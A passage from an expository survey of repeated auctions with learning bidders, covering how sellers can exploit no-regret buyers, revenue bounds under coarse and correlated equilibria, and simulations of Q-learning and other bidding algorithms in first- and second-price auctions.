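The proof also starts with one positive bid b and a reserve of b. The seller's expected revenue is bq. Multiplying the slope by −q gives

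−q(V(q) − b) = bq − qV(q).

The last term, qV(q), is what the seller would earn by posting a price of V(q), since a share q of values are at least that high. Revenue is therefore this posted-price revenue minus q times the slope. If the reserve is 0, the slope is −b and the matching posted price is 0, so the slope term accounts for the whole revenue, bq.

No posted price earns more than the Myerson revenue. If s_t is the slope in round t and q_t the buyer's choice, adding up all the rounds gives

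total revenue ≤ T × Myerson revenue + Σ (0 − q_t) s_t.

The sum on the right is a kind of regret. It compares a learner who earns q_t s_t in each round with one who always sets q to 0, which means always bidding 0. If the first learner has regret of at most R(T) on these payoffs, the seller earns at most R(T) more than T times the Myerson revenue. The same calculation works for any number of bids.

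Cai, Luo and colleagues call this linearized regret. The buyer's true payoff is concave, so it never rises above its tangent line at her current choice. Low linearized regret therefore guarantees low ordinary regret, but the reverse is false. For example, the buyer who switched only for values up to 1/2 had negative ordinary regret but a linearized regret of 1/64 per round against bidding 0.

The payoff q_t s_t counts every winning value as if it were only V(q_t), the value at the cutoff, so past gains do not keep the buyer from adjusting her bids. A mean-based buyer who keeps separate records for each value records a gain of 0.55 for the bid of 1/4 each time a value of 0.8 wins at that price, and the bid builds up a long lead. A buyer who learns from the slope instead increases the share of values that get this bid until the cutoff value is 1/4. The slope is then zero, and the lead stops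 growing however long the reserve stays at 1/4.

### Any no-regret algorithm will do

Kumar and colleagues used this identity only for a simplified, continuous-time version of gradient ascent. Their full proof was longer and specific to gradient ascent. They also stressed that their algorithm is agile, meaning that it returns to the allowed range after every step. A lazy version, which keeps an unlimited running total and returns to the range only when it chooses a bid, is mean-based, and the seller can exploit it if the buyer runs it in the usual way.

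In 2026, Zhao and Cai, Luo and colleagues independently showed that agility is not essential. Any no-regret algorithm is robust if it learns from the right payoffs, including the lazy version and multiplicative weights. In a first-price auction, the buyer does the following in each round:

1. She asks the algorithm for a probability for each bid.
2. She treats these probabilities as shares of her values, assigning the lowest bid to the lowest values and so on upwards, and makes the bid assigned to her current value.
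3. After the auction, she looks up the minimum winning bid and works out the lowest value at which she would have won.
4. She tells the algorithm what each bid would have earned if the item had been worth exactly that cutoff value to her.

Suppose her values are uniform on [0, 1] and the algorithm gives probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% to bids of 0, 0.2 and 0.4. With a value of 0.9, she bids 0.4. If the minimum winning bid is 0.2, the cutoff value is 0.5. The algorithm therefore records payoffs of 0, 0.3 and 0.1 for the three bids, using the cutoff of 0.5 instead of her actual value of 0.9. It needs only one set of weights for all values, whereas the mean-based buyer kept a separate set for each.

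The two papers extend the result in different directions. The table leaves out constant factors.

| | Kumar and colleagues | Cai, Luo and colleagues | Zhao |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | Gradient ascent | Any no-regret algorithm | Any no-regret algorithm |
| Seller's excess revenue, known distribution | √(TK) | √(T log K) with multiplicative weights | n√(T log K) with multiplicative weights |
| Seller's excess revenue, unknown distribution | K√T, if no values are too concentrated | √(T(log K + log T)), with high probability | Not covered |
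| Auction formats | First-price with reserves | First-price with reserves | Most common formats, which may change every round |
| Learning buyers | One, or several with the unknown-distribution version | One | n |

For a million rounds (T) and 100 positive bids (K), √(TK) is 10,000 and √(T log K) is about 2,100. The difference matters most when the buyer can bid any amount and has to choose a list of bids. A longer list contains better bids but slows gradient ascent much more than it slows multiplicative weights.

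Cai, Luo and colleagues can keep the seller's total excess over the one-shot optimum below a constant, however many auctions are held. The revenue bound requires the buyer to have low regret only against always bidding 0. They therefore use a known method to combine multiplicative weights with a second algorithm that always bids 0, so that the buyer never falls more than a constant behind the second algorithm. The buyer's ordinary regret is then of order √(T log K) + √(T log T).

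A buyer who does not know her distribution of values cannot calculate the cutoff value. Kumar and colleagues have her act as if her values were uniformly distributed. This works, but the bounds get worse if many of her values lie close together. Cai, Luo and colleagues have her estimate the distribution from the values she has seen and then shift some probability to a value of 0. The estimated distribution then very likely understates her values, so its Myerson revenue is no higher than that of the true distribution. In a game of a million rounds, she would shift about 3% of the probability after 10,000 rounds to get a guarantee that holds 99% of the time. The shift shrinks as she sees more values.

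Zhao's result covers every format in which a higher bid never reduces the chance of winning and a bid of 0 costs nothing. This includes first-price, second-price and all-pay auctions with reserves, as well as the scheme that first gives items away and then charges a high price, but it excludes auctions with a compulsory entry fee. For each round, Zhao constructs an imaginary auction in which bidders report their values and the winner is whoever would have won the real auction. Its payments make honest reporting optimal, so it earns at most the Myerson revenue. The difference between real and imaginary revenue is again a sum of the bidders' linearized regrets.

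Limiting each buyer's payments separately would give a weaker result. With two buyers whose values are uniform on [0, 1], the single-buyer bound allows revenue of 1/4 from each, or 1/2 in total, but the Myerson revenue for the pair is only 5/12. Zhao's bound is 5/12 plus the vanishing term.

Kumar and colleagues prove their result for several buyers differently. They show that a buyer can gain at most order √T in total by giving the bidding software false values, which is a limit on value-swap regret. This limit is useful in itself because advertisers often tell such software what a click is worth to them. By contrast, with mean-based software and the falling reserve above, a buyer with a value above 1/2 would gain 1/16 a round by reporting a value just over 1/4.

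### Manipulation by a rival bidder

A rival bidder can also manipulate a learner, but he wants her to bid low, whereas the seller wants her to keep bidding high. Rubinstein and Zhao (2024), in *Strategizing against No-Regret Learners in First-Price Auctions*, study a rival who knows the learner's algorithm. They compare his payoff with his Stackelberg payoff, the most he could get in a single auction by committing in advance to a bid or a random mixture of bids.

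Suppose the item is worth 1 to both the learner and her rival, both know this, and ties go to the learner. Without commitment, they compete until both bid about 1 and gain nothing. But the rival could commit to bidding 0 about 37% of the time and otherwise a random amount up to 0.63, with probabilities chosen so that no positive bid earns the learner more than a bid of 0. She then bids 0 and wins whenever he also bids 0. Each earns about 0.37 on average.

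Rubinstein and Zhao prove that if the learner's value is fixed and known, the rival cannot average more than his Stackelberg payoff against a mean-based no-regret learner. For any strategy he uses over many rounds, some sequence of bids fixed in advance does almost as well, and the learner's best response to the average of that sequence is to bid about 0. He could therefore get the same result by drawing one of those bids at random in a single auction. But if the learner's value is private and changes every round, there are auctions in which the rival earns much more than his Stackelberg payoff against every mean-based learner.

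A stricter standard, called polytope swap regret, also protects the learner here. It applies swap regret to whole bidding rules, each of which assigns a bid to every value. Mansour and colleagues (2022) had shown that a learner without this regret holds any opponent to his Stackelberg payoff. Rubinstein and Zhao prove a converse: if an algorithm has high polytope swap regret in some game where no value is extremely rare, an opponent can exploit it in some other game. That other game need not be an auction, so a simpler algorithm might still be safe in first-price auctions.

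The algorithms that learn from cutoff values lack this protection. Their guarantees limit what the seller collects, but not what a rival might gain by teaching the learner to bid low. Zhao does not analyze such manipulation, but gives an example in which agile gradient descent has high swap regret.

### What the guarantees assume

The buyer must learn the minimum winning bid after every auction, including those she loses. Google and many other platforms provide this information, so the assumption is reasonable for much of display advertising. For Zhao's wider class of formats, the buyer must also be able to work out what she would have won and paid with every possible bid. A buyer who sees only her own results can use the slower algorithm of Braverman and colleagues.

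A more doubtful assumption is that the buyer's current value is independent of the reserve and of rival bids. Kumar and colleagues consider this realistic in markets with many participants, but an ad exchange may know much of what an advertiser knows about the person loading a page. If the exchange could predict the advertiser's value and set the reserve just below it, a no-regret advertiser would learn to pay almost her full value, and the seller would earn well above the Myerson revenue. Rivals who want to reach the same person may also bid more when the advertiser's value is high. The proofs also require that the buyer's distribution of values never changes, which excludes seasonal demand, for example.

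None of these algorithms handles a budget, although many advertisers have one. With a budget, winning an item has an additional cost because it leaves less money for later auctions. Kumar and colleagues mention an existing algorithm for first-price auctions with budgets, but they class it as mean-based and therefore open to exploitation.

Zhao's limit on total revenue applies only if every bidder uses an algorithm of this kind. A single buyer who uses one in a first-price auction still limits her own payments however her rivals bid, as long as their bids do not depend on her current value.

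A robust buyer may not end up better off than a mean-based one, however. In the example with the falling reserve, a mean-based buyer earns 0.176 a round. A seller who knows that the buyer is robust has no reason to lower the reserve and could leave it at 1/4 throughout. The seller would then earn the Myerson revenue of 1/8, and the buyer would earn only 0.158. With a reserve of 1/8, the seller's revenue would be the same but the buyer would earn 0.245.

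Kumar and colleagues note that the platform running the auctions often also supplies the bidding software. This makes it realistic to assume that the seller knows the algorithm, but gives the platform a reason not to offer one that limits its revenue. They argue that platforms would benefit in other ways, since advertisers would report their values honestly and nobody would gain by constantly changing reserves.

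## How low revenue can fall when every bidder learns

In the last two sections, the seller changed her reserves from round to round to exploit a learning buyer. Suppose instead that she runs the same first-price auction in every round, without a reserve, and several bidders learn against one another. Her revenue is still at risk, because the bidders' algorithms may keep bids low even if the bidders have no agreement to do so.

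For now, each bidder's value is the same in every round. The benchmark for revenue is the second-highest value, v₂, which the seller earns in a second-price auction with truthful bidders. The seller also earns v₂ in a single first-price auction if the bidders know each other's values and never bid above their own, because at any lower price a losing bidder would want to outbid the winner.

### What learning bidders converge to

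After many rounds, count how often each combination of bids has occurred. These frequencies form a joint distribution over bids. Imagine a mediator who draws a combination from this distribution and privately tells each bidder what to bid. The distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium, or coarse equilibrium for short, if no bidder would gain by choosing a fixed bid before hearing from the mediator:

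E[u_i(b_i, b_−i)] ≥ E[u_i(b′, b_−i)] for every bidder i and every fixed bid b′,

where u_i is her payoff, b_i her recommended bid and b_−i the other bids. It is a correlated equilibrium if no bidder would gain by changing her bid after hearing the recommendation:

E[u_i(b_i, b_−i)] ≥ E[u_i(f(b_i), b_−i)] for every bidder i and every rule f that replaces bids with other bids.

A bidder's average regret is the most she could have gained per auction by always making the same bid. Her average swap regret is the most she could have gained per auction by using a rule that replaces each bid value she used with another. If every bidder's average regret goes to zero, the distribution of their bids over time approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. If their average swap regret also goes to zero, it approaches the smaller set of correlated equilibria. The bids themselves need not converge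 in either case.

*Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) gives an example that separates the two. Two bidders both value the item at 1, and each wins half of the ties. In each round, both make the same bid, which is 0, 0.46, 0.64 or 0.73 with equal probability. The price averages about 0.46, so each bidder earns 0.271 a round on average. The table shows what a bidder would earn with a fixed bid instead.

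| Fixed bid just above | Share of rounds won | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/4 | 0.25 |
| 0.46 | 1/2 | 0.27 |
| 0.64 | 3/4 | 0.27 |
| 0.73 | 1 | 0.27 |

No fixed bid earns more than 0.271, so this is a coarse equilibrium, in which the seller earns less than half of v₂. It is not a correlated equilibrium, because a bidder told to bid 0.46 knows that her rival is bidding 0.46 too. By bidding 0.47 in those rounds, she would win all of them and earn 0.53 a round instead of 0.27.

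### Why correlated equilibrium protects the seller

Feldman, Lucier and Nisan (2016), in *Correlated and Coarse Equilibria of Single-Item Auctions*, prove that some bidder can always gain by changing her bid when the price can fall below the second-highest value, v₂. Suppose the lowest price that ever occurs is less than v₂, and consider the rounds where the price is at or just above this minimum. At least one of the two bidders with the highest values wins no more than half of these rounds. If she bid slightly more whenever the mediator recommended a bid this low, she would win all of these rounds and pay only slightly more in the ones she was already winning. She would gain by this, so the distribution is not a correlated equilibrium.

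The price in a correlated equilibrium is therefore never below v₂. It can be higher if the losing bidder bids above her value, which costs her nothing as long as she loses. If nobody overbids, the price is exactly v₂.

### The worst coarse equilibrium

A bidder with a fixed bid cannot target the cheap rounds. To win the rounds in which the price is 0.46, she has to bid more than 0.46, and she then pays that much even when her rival bids 0. The worst coarse equilibrium makes full use of this. Feldman, Lucier and Nisan again take two bidders with a value of 1 who always make the same bid, but now the probability that this bid is at most x is

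F(x) = 1/(e(1 − x)) for x between 0 and 1 − 1/e.

Both bidders bid 0 in about 37% of rounds and never bid more than 0.63. A bidder who always bids x wins with probability F(x) and gains 1 − x from each win, which averages 1/e per round whatever x is. The price averages 1 − 2/e, so the seller earns about 0.26 per round and the two bidders get the remaining 2/e, or 1/e each. Each bidder therefore earns the same on average by following the mediator as by making a fixed bid.

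Revenue cannot fall any further. Suppose each bidder earns α. No fixed bid may earn more than this, so F(x) is at most α/(1 − x), and the average price is at least 1 − α + α ln α. The bidders earn 2α between them, which leaves the seller 1 − 2α. This meets the lower bound on the average price only if α is at most 1/e, so revenue is at least 1 − 2/e, or about 0.26. Feldman and colleagues extend the argument to any number of bidders with any values, and find that revenue is at least 26% of v₂.

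This minimum rises quickly with the number of bidders. If n bidders all have the same value, revenue is at least 1 − n/eⁿ⁻¹ of that value, which is 59% with three bidders, 91% with five and over 99% with ten. A large gap between the two highest values also helps the seller, because the stronger bidder would rather pay the second-highest value every time than sometimes lose. In an example with values of 1 and 2, the price averages 0.91.

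Some no-regret algorithms reach the worst case. Kolumbus and Nisan describe a pair that colludes by following a prearranged sequence of bids, with frequencies chosen to produce that outcome. If either bidder departs from the sequence, the other switches permanently to an ordinary no-regret algorithm, so neither can end up with much regret. So 26% is the most revenue that the no-regret property alone can guarantee, but it is not a forecast for bidders who choose their algorithms independently.

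### How long no-swap-regret learners take

A real learner's swap regret is small but not zero after a finite number of rounds. Ipsen and Skoulakis (2026), in *Revenue Guarantees of No-Swap-Regret Dynamics in First Price Auctions*, work out what this costs the seller when bids are multiples of 1/k and nobody overbids. If no bidder's average swap regret exceeds ε, average revenue is at least

v₂ − 3/k − (a constant) × εk².

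Ipsen and Skoulakis prove this with linear programming. Their program minimizes the seller's revenue over joint distributions of bids, subject to the condition that no bidder gains more than ε by replacing one bid with another. The dual gives each possible replacement a weight of zero or more. Any weights that satisfy the dual's constraints give a lower bound on revenue, so it is enough to find one good set. Ipsen and Skoulakis give a weight of 1 to every replacement in which one of the two highest-value bidders raises her bid to at most v₂ − 2/k, and 0 to all others.

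Suppose two bidders each have a value of 1, bids are multiples of 0.1 and both bid 0.5. Each expects to earn 0.25. If one of them raised her bid to 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8, she would earn 0.4, 0.3 or 0.2. Compared with 0.25, these are changes of 0.15, 0.05 and −0.05, which add up to 0.15. The total for both bidders is 0.30, and adding the revenue of 0.5 gives 0.8. Ipsen and Skoulakis show that this sum is at least v₂ − 3/k, here 0.7, for every possible combination of bids. So when revenue in a round is below 0.7, at least one bidder could have earned more by raising her bid. Since each replacement gains at most ε on average and there are 72 replacements in this example, average revenue is at least 0.7 − 72ε.

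With Blum and Mansour's algorithm, the bidders need on the order of k⁵/ε² rounds to bring revenue within about 3/k + ε of v₂. Extending the earlier proofs would have given a bound that grows faster than any fixed power of k. Leaving out constants, the new bound is still ten million rounds when the bid step and ε are both 0.1, and a hundred trillion when both are 0.01.

In simulations with bid steps of 0.1, revenue always rose above v₂ − 0.1 long before the bound guaranteed it would. Smaller steps raised final revenue but slowed learning. Ipsen and Skoulakis conjecture that the loss from imperfect learning is proportional to ε rather than εk², which would cut the hundred trillion rounds to about a million.

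### Items of uncertain value

Some facts about an item matter to all bidders alike, such as whether a visitor to a web page is a person or a bot. In *Coarse Revenue Guarantee in First Price Auction and Beyond*, Zhang (2024, last revised October 2026) studies items whose value is the same for every bidder but changes from round to round. The seller knows how the values are distributed but not what the bidders know about each item. Zhang looks for the lowest revenue in any coarse equilibrium, whatever the bidders know.

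Suppose the item is worth 0 or 1 with equal probability. Two bidders both see its value, and both bid a third of it. The seller earns 1/3 half the time, or 1/6 on average, out of a surplus of 1/2. Each bidder also earns 1/6. Neither could do better with a fixed bid:

- A positive bid below 1/3 wins only worthless items, so it loses money. A bid of 0 earns nothing.
- A bid of exactly 1/3 wins all the worthless items and half of the good ones, and breaks even.
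- A bid above 1/3 wins everything. The items are worth 1/2 on average, so it earns less than 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6.

The fixed bids are unattractive because they risk winning worthless items at a high price. But a bidder who changed her bid only when the item was worth 1 could bid just over 1/3 and almost double her payoff. The example therefore works only if bidders use what they know when they bid but ignore it when they measure their regret. Bidding software that learns separately for different kinds of item would be harder to keep at such low bids, and Zhang notes that the seller's revenue guarantee can then be higher.

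Revenue can fall further, and Zhang's formula gives a minimum of about 0.04 for this item, or 8% of the surplus. At that minimum, both bidders bid 0 in 73% of rounds, including almost half of the rounds in which the item is worth 1.

Zhang proves that the search for the worst case can be limited to equilibria in which all the bidders make the same bid. The proof converts any coarse equilibrium with N bidders into one of this kind. In each round, it replaces all the bids with the highest one, with probability (N − 1)/N, or with the second-highest, with probability 1/N. The highest competing bid, which a fixed bid must beat, then has the same distribution that a randomly chosen bidder faced before, so fixed bids earn as much on average as they did. But the price is lower on average, so the bidders earn more than before by following the equilibrium.

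In the worst case for the seller, with two bidders and values spread evenly between 0 and 1, both bid 0 when the item is worth less than 0.673. Above that, they bid the same amount, which rises with the value and reaches 0.27 when the item is worth 1. A bidder who always bid just above 0 would win every item worth less than 0.673, earning 0.673²/2, or about 0.226 a round. Each bidder must earn at least this much, or they would do better by switching to that fixed bid. In the worst case each earns exactly this much, so the seller gets only 0.047 of the item's average value of 0.5.

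The seller's minimum revenue rises with the number of bidders, because they have to share the surplus and each needs a large enough share to keep bidding low. The last column shows the minimum that Bergemann, Brooks and Morris found in 2017 for bidders who bid optimally given everything they know.

| Bidders | Minimum in coarse equilibrium | Minimum if bidders respond optimally |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.047 | 0.167 |
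| 3 | 0.094 | 0.200 |
| 5 | 0.145 | 0.222 |
| 10 | 0.192 | 0.237 |
| 100 | 0.242 | 0.249 |

Both columns approach 1/4, half the items' average value. The gap between them shrinks roughly in proportion to (log N)/N.

A reserve price helps when there are few bidders, because they can no longer get items for nothing. With two bidders, the best reserve more than doubles the minimum:

| Reserve | Minimum revenue | Share of items unsold |
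|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.047 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.055 | 5% |
| 0.05 | 0.081 | 25% |
| 0.10 | 0.100 | 46% |
| 0.148 | 0.106 | 62% |
| 0.20 | 0.104 | 66% |

With a low reserve, the bidders in the worst case bid exactly the reserve for many of the items they would get free without one. As the reserve rises, they stay out more often instead. A reserve of 1/2, which was best for independent private values in a single auction, guarantees the seller no revenue here, because if everyone stays out, a bidder who enters with a fixed bid of 1/2 or more cannot expect a profit.

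First-price auctions have the highest minimum revenue of the formats that Zhang compares. In a second-price or ascending auction, revenue can fall to zero. This happens when one bidder always bids the highest possible value and the others bid 0, so she gets every item free. To win anything, a rival would have to match her bid and pay it. In a first-price auction, she would have to pay her own high bid, so this arrangement would not last.

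When values differ between bidders, Zhang gives only a lower bound on revenue. For the two buyers from the start of this report, with independent values between 0 and 1, the bound is about 0.018, compared with revenue of 1/3 in the one-shot equilibrium. Zhang leaves open whether revenue can fall that low.

### What standard algorithms reach in first-price auctions

Standard algorithms do much better than the worst case, because most of them also stop making bids that have had low average payoffs. In Kolumbus and Nisan's example with four possible bids, a bid of 0 ties in a quarter of rounds and loses the rest, so its average payoff over all rounds is 0.125. A bid of 0.47 would average 0.265. A mean-based learner would therefore stop bidding 0, and the equilibrium would not last.

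*Nash Convergence of Mean-Based Learning Algorithms in First Price Auctions* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2023) shows the outcome of this process when values stay fixed. Suppose two bidders each value the item at 10 and can bid whole numbers from 0 to 9. The table shows what a bidder earns by bidding low against a rival who also bids low.

| Rival's bid | Payoff from bidding 0 | Payoff from bidding 1 | Payoff from bidding 2 |
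|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 9 | 8 |
| 1 | 0 | 4.5 | 8 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

A bid of 1 does at least as well as a bid of 0 whatever the rival does, so both bidders learn not to bid 0. The first row then no longer matters, and in the remaining rows a bid of 2 does at least as well as a bid of 1. The bidders give up one low bid after another until they reach 8. If both bid 8, each earns 1 on average, and a bidder who switched to 9 would also earn 1. Two bidders may therefore stop at 8 or go on to 9. In experiments, the same algorithm sometimes stopped at 8 and sometimes went on to 9. With three bidders, a shared bid of 8 earns each only 2/3, so all three end up at 9.

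The proof covers every mean-based algorithm but gives little information about how quickly bidders learn. For two bidders who each have a value of 10, the number of rounds the proof allows grows by a factor of at least 160 with each further bid they stop using.

If only one bidder has the highest value, the bids may never settle. With values of 10, 7 and 7, three bidders who always choose the bid with the best record can repeat the bids (7, 6, 1), (7, 1, 6) and (7, 1, 1) forever. The last combination is not a Nash equilibrium, because the first bidder could win with a bid of 2. But she bids 7 every time, so the seller earns v₂ in every round even though the bids never converge.

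Kolumbus and Nisan study two mean-based no-regret learners whose values may be equal or different. They prove that if the learners' bid frequencies converge, the bidder with the higher value almost always wins and pays about the lower value, v₂. They conjecture that bidders using multiplicative weights always reach this outcome.

The convergence assumption is unnecessary for gradient ascent, another common algorithm. Ahunbay, Zheng and Lin (2026), in *Gradient Dynamics in First-Price Auctions*, study bidders who use it to adjust the probability of each bid. If the two bidders with the highest values do this and nobody overbids, long-run average revenue is at least v₂ minus two bid steps. This holds however many bidders share the highest value and however the others bid. If the highest value exceeds v₂ by more than two steps, average revenue converges to v₂.

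Gradient ascent is not mean-based, and in some games it keeps playing actions that are always worse than some other action. Ahunbay and colleagues therefore needed a different proof that low bids disappear. They construct a function of the probabilities bidders assign to their bids, which would keep growing if the lowest bids remained common. The function has a maximum, so the lowest bids must become rare. They then repeat the argument for the next-lowest bids.

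*Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (Nisan and Zerah, 2026) proves a broader result that covers both mean-based and no-swap-regret learners, but applies it to sellers who compete on price. The result concerns actions that earn strictly less than some alternative whatever the other players do. Low bids in a first-price auction usually don't meet this condition, since bids of 0 and 1 both earn nothing against a rival who bids 5, so the theorem does not rule them out.

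The favorable revenue results for first-price auctions also do not extend to auctions of several ad slots at once. Kolumbus and Nisan simulated two bidders who valued clicks equally and competed for two slots, one with twice as many clicks as the other. Each bidder paid their own bid per click. In Nash equilibrium, the seller gets 33% of the welfare. When the bidders used multiplicative-weights algorithms, the seller got 31%, and the bids rose and fell together without ever settling. When the advertisers also chose strategically what values to report to their own software, the seller's share fell to 11%.

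### Losing bidders in second-price auctions

In a second-price auction, truthful bidding is optimal, but the seller's revenue depends on the losing bid, and a bidder who always loses has no way to learn what to bid. Kolumbus and Nisan simulated two multiplicative-weights bidders with values of 1 and 0.5. The stronger bidder soon learned to bid above 0.5 and won every auction after that. Since all the weaker bidder's bids now earned zero, their relative weights stopped changing, and it kept making many bids well below 0.5. The price averaged about 0.27, little more than half the weaker bidder's value.

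This gives advertisers a reason to misreport their values to their own software. A bidder with a value of 0.4 would always lose to a rival with a value of 0.5. If she reported a value of 1, she would always win, at an average price of about 0.27. In a first-price auction between mean-based learners whose bids converge, the winner pays about v₂, so misreporting would gain her nothing in the long run.

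First-price auctions are therefore better for the seller when values are fixed and bidders use these algorithms, but the ranking depends on both conditions. In the simulations covered in the next section, Q-learning bidders bid low in first-price auctions and bid their true values in second-price ones. If values change every round, the weaker bidder sometimes becomes the stronger one and gets a chance to learn. Feng and colleagues (2021) showed that bidders who draw new values each round behave as standard theory predicts in both formats.

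Aggarwal, Perlroth and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents*, find the same weakness generally in deterministic auctions where honest bidding is optimal, when the bidders learn using multiplicative weights. The loser never learns to bid her full value if the winner's learning rate is at least as high as hers. If her rate is higher, she does learn to bid her full value in second-price auctions and many others.

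Aggarwal and colleagues propose letting the weaker bidder win occasionally. For example, in 1% of rounds the seller could pick a bidder at random and sell to her at a random price if her bid is at least that high. Because the price is random, as in Huh and Kandasamy's method, honest bidding would earn the weaker bidder strictly more than any other bid. They prove that mean-based learners who never overbid become honest in any auction with this property, and show how to give it to any truthful auction while changing the outcomes as little as the seller likes. In the example with values of 1 and 0.5, revenue would rise from 0.27 to almost 0.5. A randomised auction can therefore earn more than a second-price auction with the best reserve, which is impossible against the rational bidders of Myerson's theorem.

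Randomness also costs the seller money, since the item sometimes goes to the wrong bidder or to nobody. More randomness speeds up learning but wastes revenue once the bidders are honest. If the seller must use one auction for all T rounds, her loss compared with a second-price auction between honest bidders is on the order of T^(3/4). Over a million rounds, that is about 32,000 times the highest possible value, ignoring constants and logarithms. Starting with a heavily randomised auction and later switching to an ordinary second-price auction reduces the loss to the order of √T, or about 1,000 times the highest possible value. She must fix the date of the switch in advance, because if it depended on the bids, the bidders would again have a reason to consider how the seller would react to their bids.

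## Evidence from simulated bidders and advertising exchanges

The guarantees in the last section cover bidders with low regret and bidders who stop using bids with poor average payoffs. Simple bidding software may not fit either description, and in simulations some kinds have left the seller with about a quarter of the competitive price. When real exchanges moved from second-price to first-price auctions, prices jumped because many bidders didn't shade their bids enough, though in several cases the rise later faded.

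### Q-learning bidders

A Q-learning bidder keeps an estimate, known as a Q-value, of what each possible bid is worth to her now and in the future, and usually makes the bid with the highest estimate. After each auction she adjusts the estimate for the bid she made, and occasionally she tries a random bid instead. The adjustment is

new Q(b) = (1 − α) Q(b) + α [payoff + γ × highest current Q],

where α is the learning rate and γ the discount factor.

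Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, had two such bidders compete in a million auctions and ran the experiment 1,000 times for each format. Both bidders valued the item at 1 and could bid any multiple of 0.05 from 0.05 to 0.95. The learning rate was 0.05 and the discount factor 0.99. At first, 2.5% of bids were random, and this share fell over time. In a single auction of either format, the only Nash equilibrium is for both to bid 0.95.

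The second-price bidders reached this equilibrium every time, and the seller earned 0.95. The first-price bidders ended up making equal bids, but the level varied widely between runs, and the seller earned 0.24 on average. That average is close to the minimum of about 0.26 for no-regret bidders in the last section, but these bidders do have regret. If both bid 0.3, each earns 0.35 a round, but either could earn 0.65 by always bidding 0.35 while the other stayed at 0.3.

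Banchio and Skrzypacz explain the low bids by what happens after one bidder outbids the other. Suppose both have been bidding 0.3. One of them tries 0.35, wins every auction and earns 0.65 a round. The other now always loses, so he tries other bids until he also arrives at 0.35. Each then earns 0.325, which is less than they earned at 0.3. Since a bidder updates only his estimate for the bid he makes, his estimate for 0.3 still dates from when both bid 0.3. Both therefore tend to go back down.

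In a second-price auction, the winner pays her rival's bid, however high her own is. She has no reason to lower her bid to just above his, so their bids are more likely to match again at a high level than at a low one.

Several further experiments support this explanation over others:

- Second-price auctions might do better because honest bidding is always optimal in them. But when the winner paid a mixture of the two bids that was close to the second-highest, bids stayed high even though honesty was no longer always optimal.
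- Random trials might miss the profitable bids in a first-price auction, since only some higher bids are profitable there. But bids stayed low when the bidders tried only neighbouring bids.
- Second-price bidders might never come across a low-bid arrangement. But when both started at 0.4, they climbed back to the top, while first-price bidders stayed low.
- When the bidders had an artificial tendency to try lower bids, second-price bids fell below the equilibrium too.

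First-price bidders kept moving between several low bids even when they bid at random in 0.1% of rounds for 100 million auctions, so they were not bidding low because they had stopped experimenting too early either.

The 2023 preprint of *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* reports that the Q-learners' starting estimates are crucial. Banchio and Skrzypacz set these estimates above the highest payoff a bidder could earn, so that each bidder would try every bid before settling on one. The figure of 0.24 is therefore a poor forecast for bidding software in general, which may start differently.

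### Revealing the minimum winning bid

The low bids almost disappear if the seller tells bidders the lowest bid that would have won. A bidder can then update her estimates for all 19 possible bids after every auction. When her rival moves from 0.3 to 0.35, she sees that 0.3 would have lost and immediately lowers her estimate for that bid. In 500 simulations with this information, first-price bids rose almost to the one-shot equilibrium.

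Google reveals this information, but another exchange might withhold it in the hope that uninformed bidders will bid too much. The auction theorists Akbarpour and Li, quoted in the trade publication AdExchanger, think this is short-sighted. Li argues that mature markets do not work that way and that bidders will demand more transparency. The simulations suggest another reason to share the information, since uninformed bidders may settle on bids that are far too low.

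Banchio and Skrzypacz warn that revealing bids could reduce revenue if bidders used more elaborate software. Their simulated bidders do not remember past bids, but software that did could use the revealed bids to detect and punish rivals who depart from a low-bid arrangement.

Other remedies worked less well in the simulations. A reserve price of 0.2 ruled out lower bids but did not make the bidders compete, and the remaining outcomes looked much the same as before. Adding a third bidder made low bids harder to sustain at a discount factor of 0.99, but low bids returned at 0.999.

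### Does the format matter for other algorithms?

In *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid*, Rawat (2023) varied many features of the simulation at once, including the auction format, number of bidders, reserve price and learning parameters. The March 2026 version covers six sets of experiments, each with hundreds of trials of up to 100,000 auctions. Because the features vary independently, Rawat can estimate the average effect of each across many settings of the others.

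| Bidders' algorithm | Effect of more bidders, as a share of average revenue | Format with higher revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, constant values | 11% | No real difference |
| Q-learning, related values | 12% | Second-price, slightly |
| Contextual bandits | Up to 29% | Second-price |
| Budget pacing | 18% to 27% | First-price |

Contextual bandits are learners that take account of information about each auction before they bid. Pacing algorithms spread a fixed budget over many auctions.

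Banchio and Skrzypacz report one main set of parameters, while Rawat averages over many, which may explain why the first row appears to contradict them. A format effect that is large in some settings, such as when bidders update only the bid they made, can shrink to almost nothing in the average. Rawat's result therefore limits how far the gap between 0.24 and 0.95 generalises, but it doesn't show that the gap was a mistake.

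The number of bidders affected revenue more than the auction format or the learning parameters did when bidders were learning, while the tightness of budgets had the largest effect when bidders used pacing. Rawat concludes that no auction format is best for every kind of bidding software, and that advice based on Q-learning could harm an exchange where most bidders use pacing.

### Bidders who maximise return on investment

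The published version of *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* explains how revenue could be low without collusion or faulty learning. An advertiser often gives a specialised firm a budget to spend as effectively as possible, rather than to return what is left over. The firm may then maximise return on investment, (v − p)/p for an item of value v bought at price p, instead of the profit v − p.

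In a second-price auction this makes no difference to how she bids, since her bid does not affect the price she pays. In a first-price auction, a lower bid brings a second benefit, because it also reduces the amount she divides by. With two bidders, values spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a small reserve r, the equilibrium bid is

v / (1 + ln(v/r)).

At a reserve of 0.05, a bidder with value 1 bids 0.25, about half what a profit-maximising bidder would bid. The table shows the seller's expected revenue under these formulas.

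| Number of bidders | Second-price | First-price, maximising return | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.34 | 0.18 | −45% |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.63 | −6% |

Nobody in this model makes a mistake. Each bidder responds optimally to the others, given her objective.

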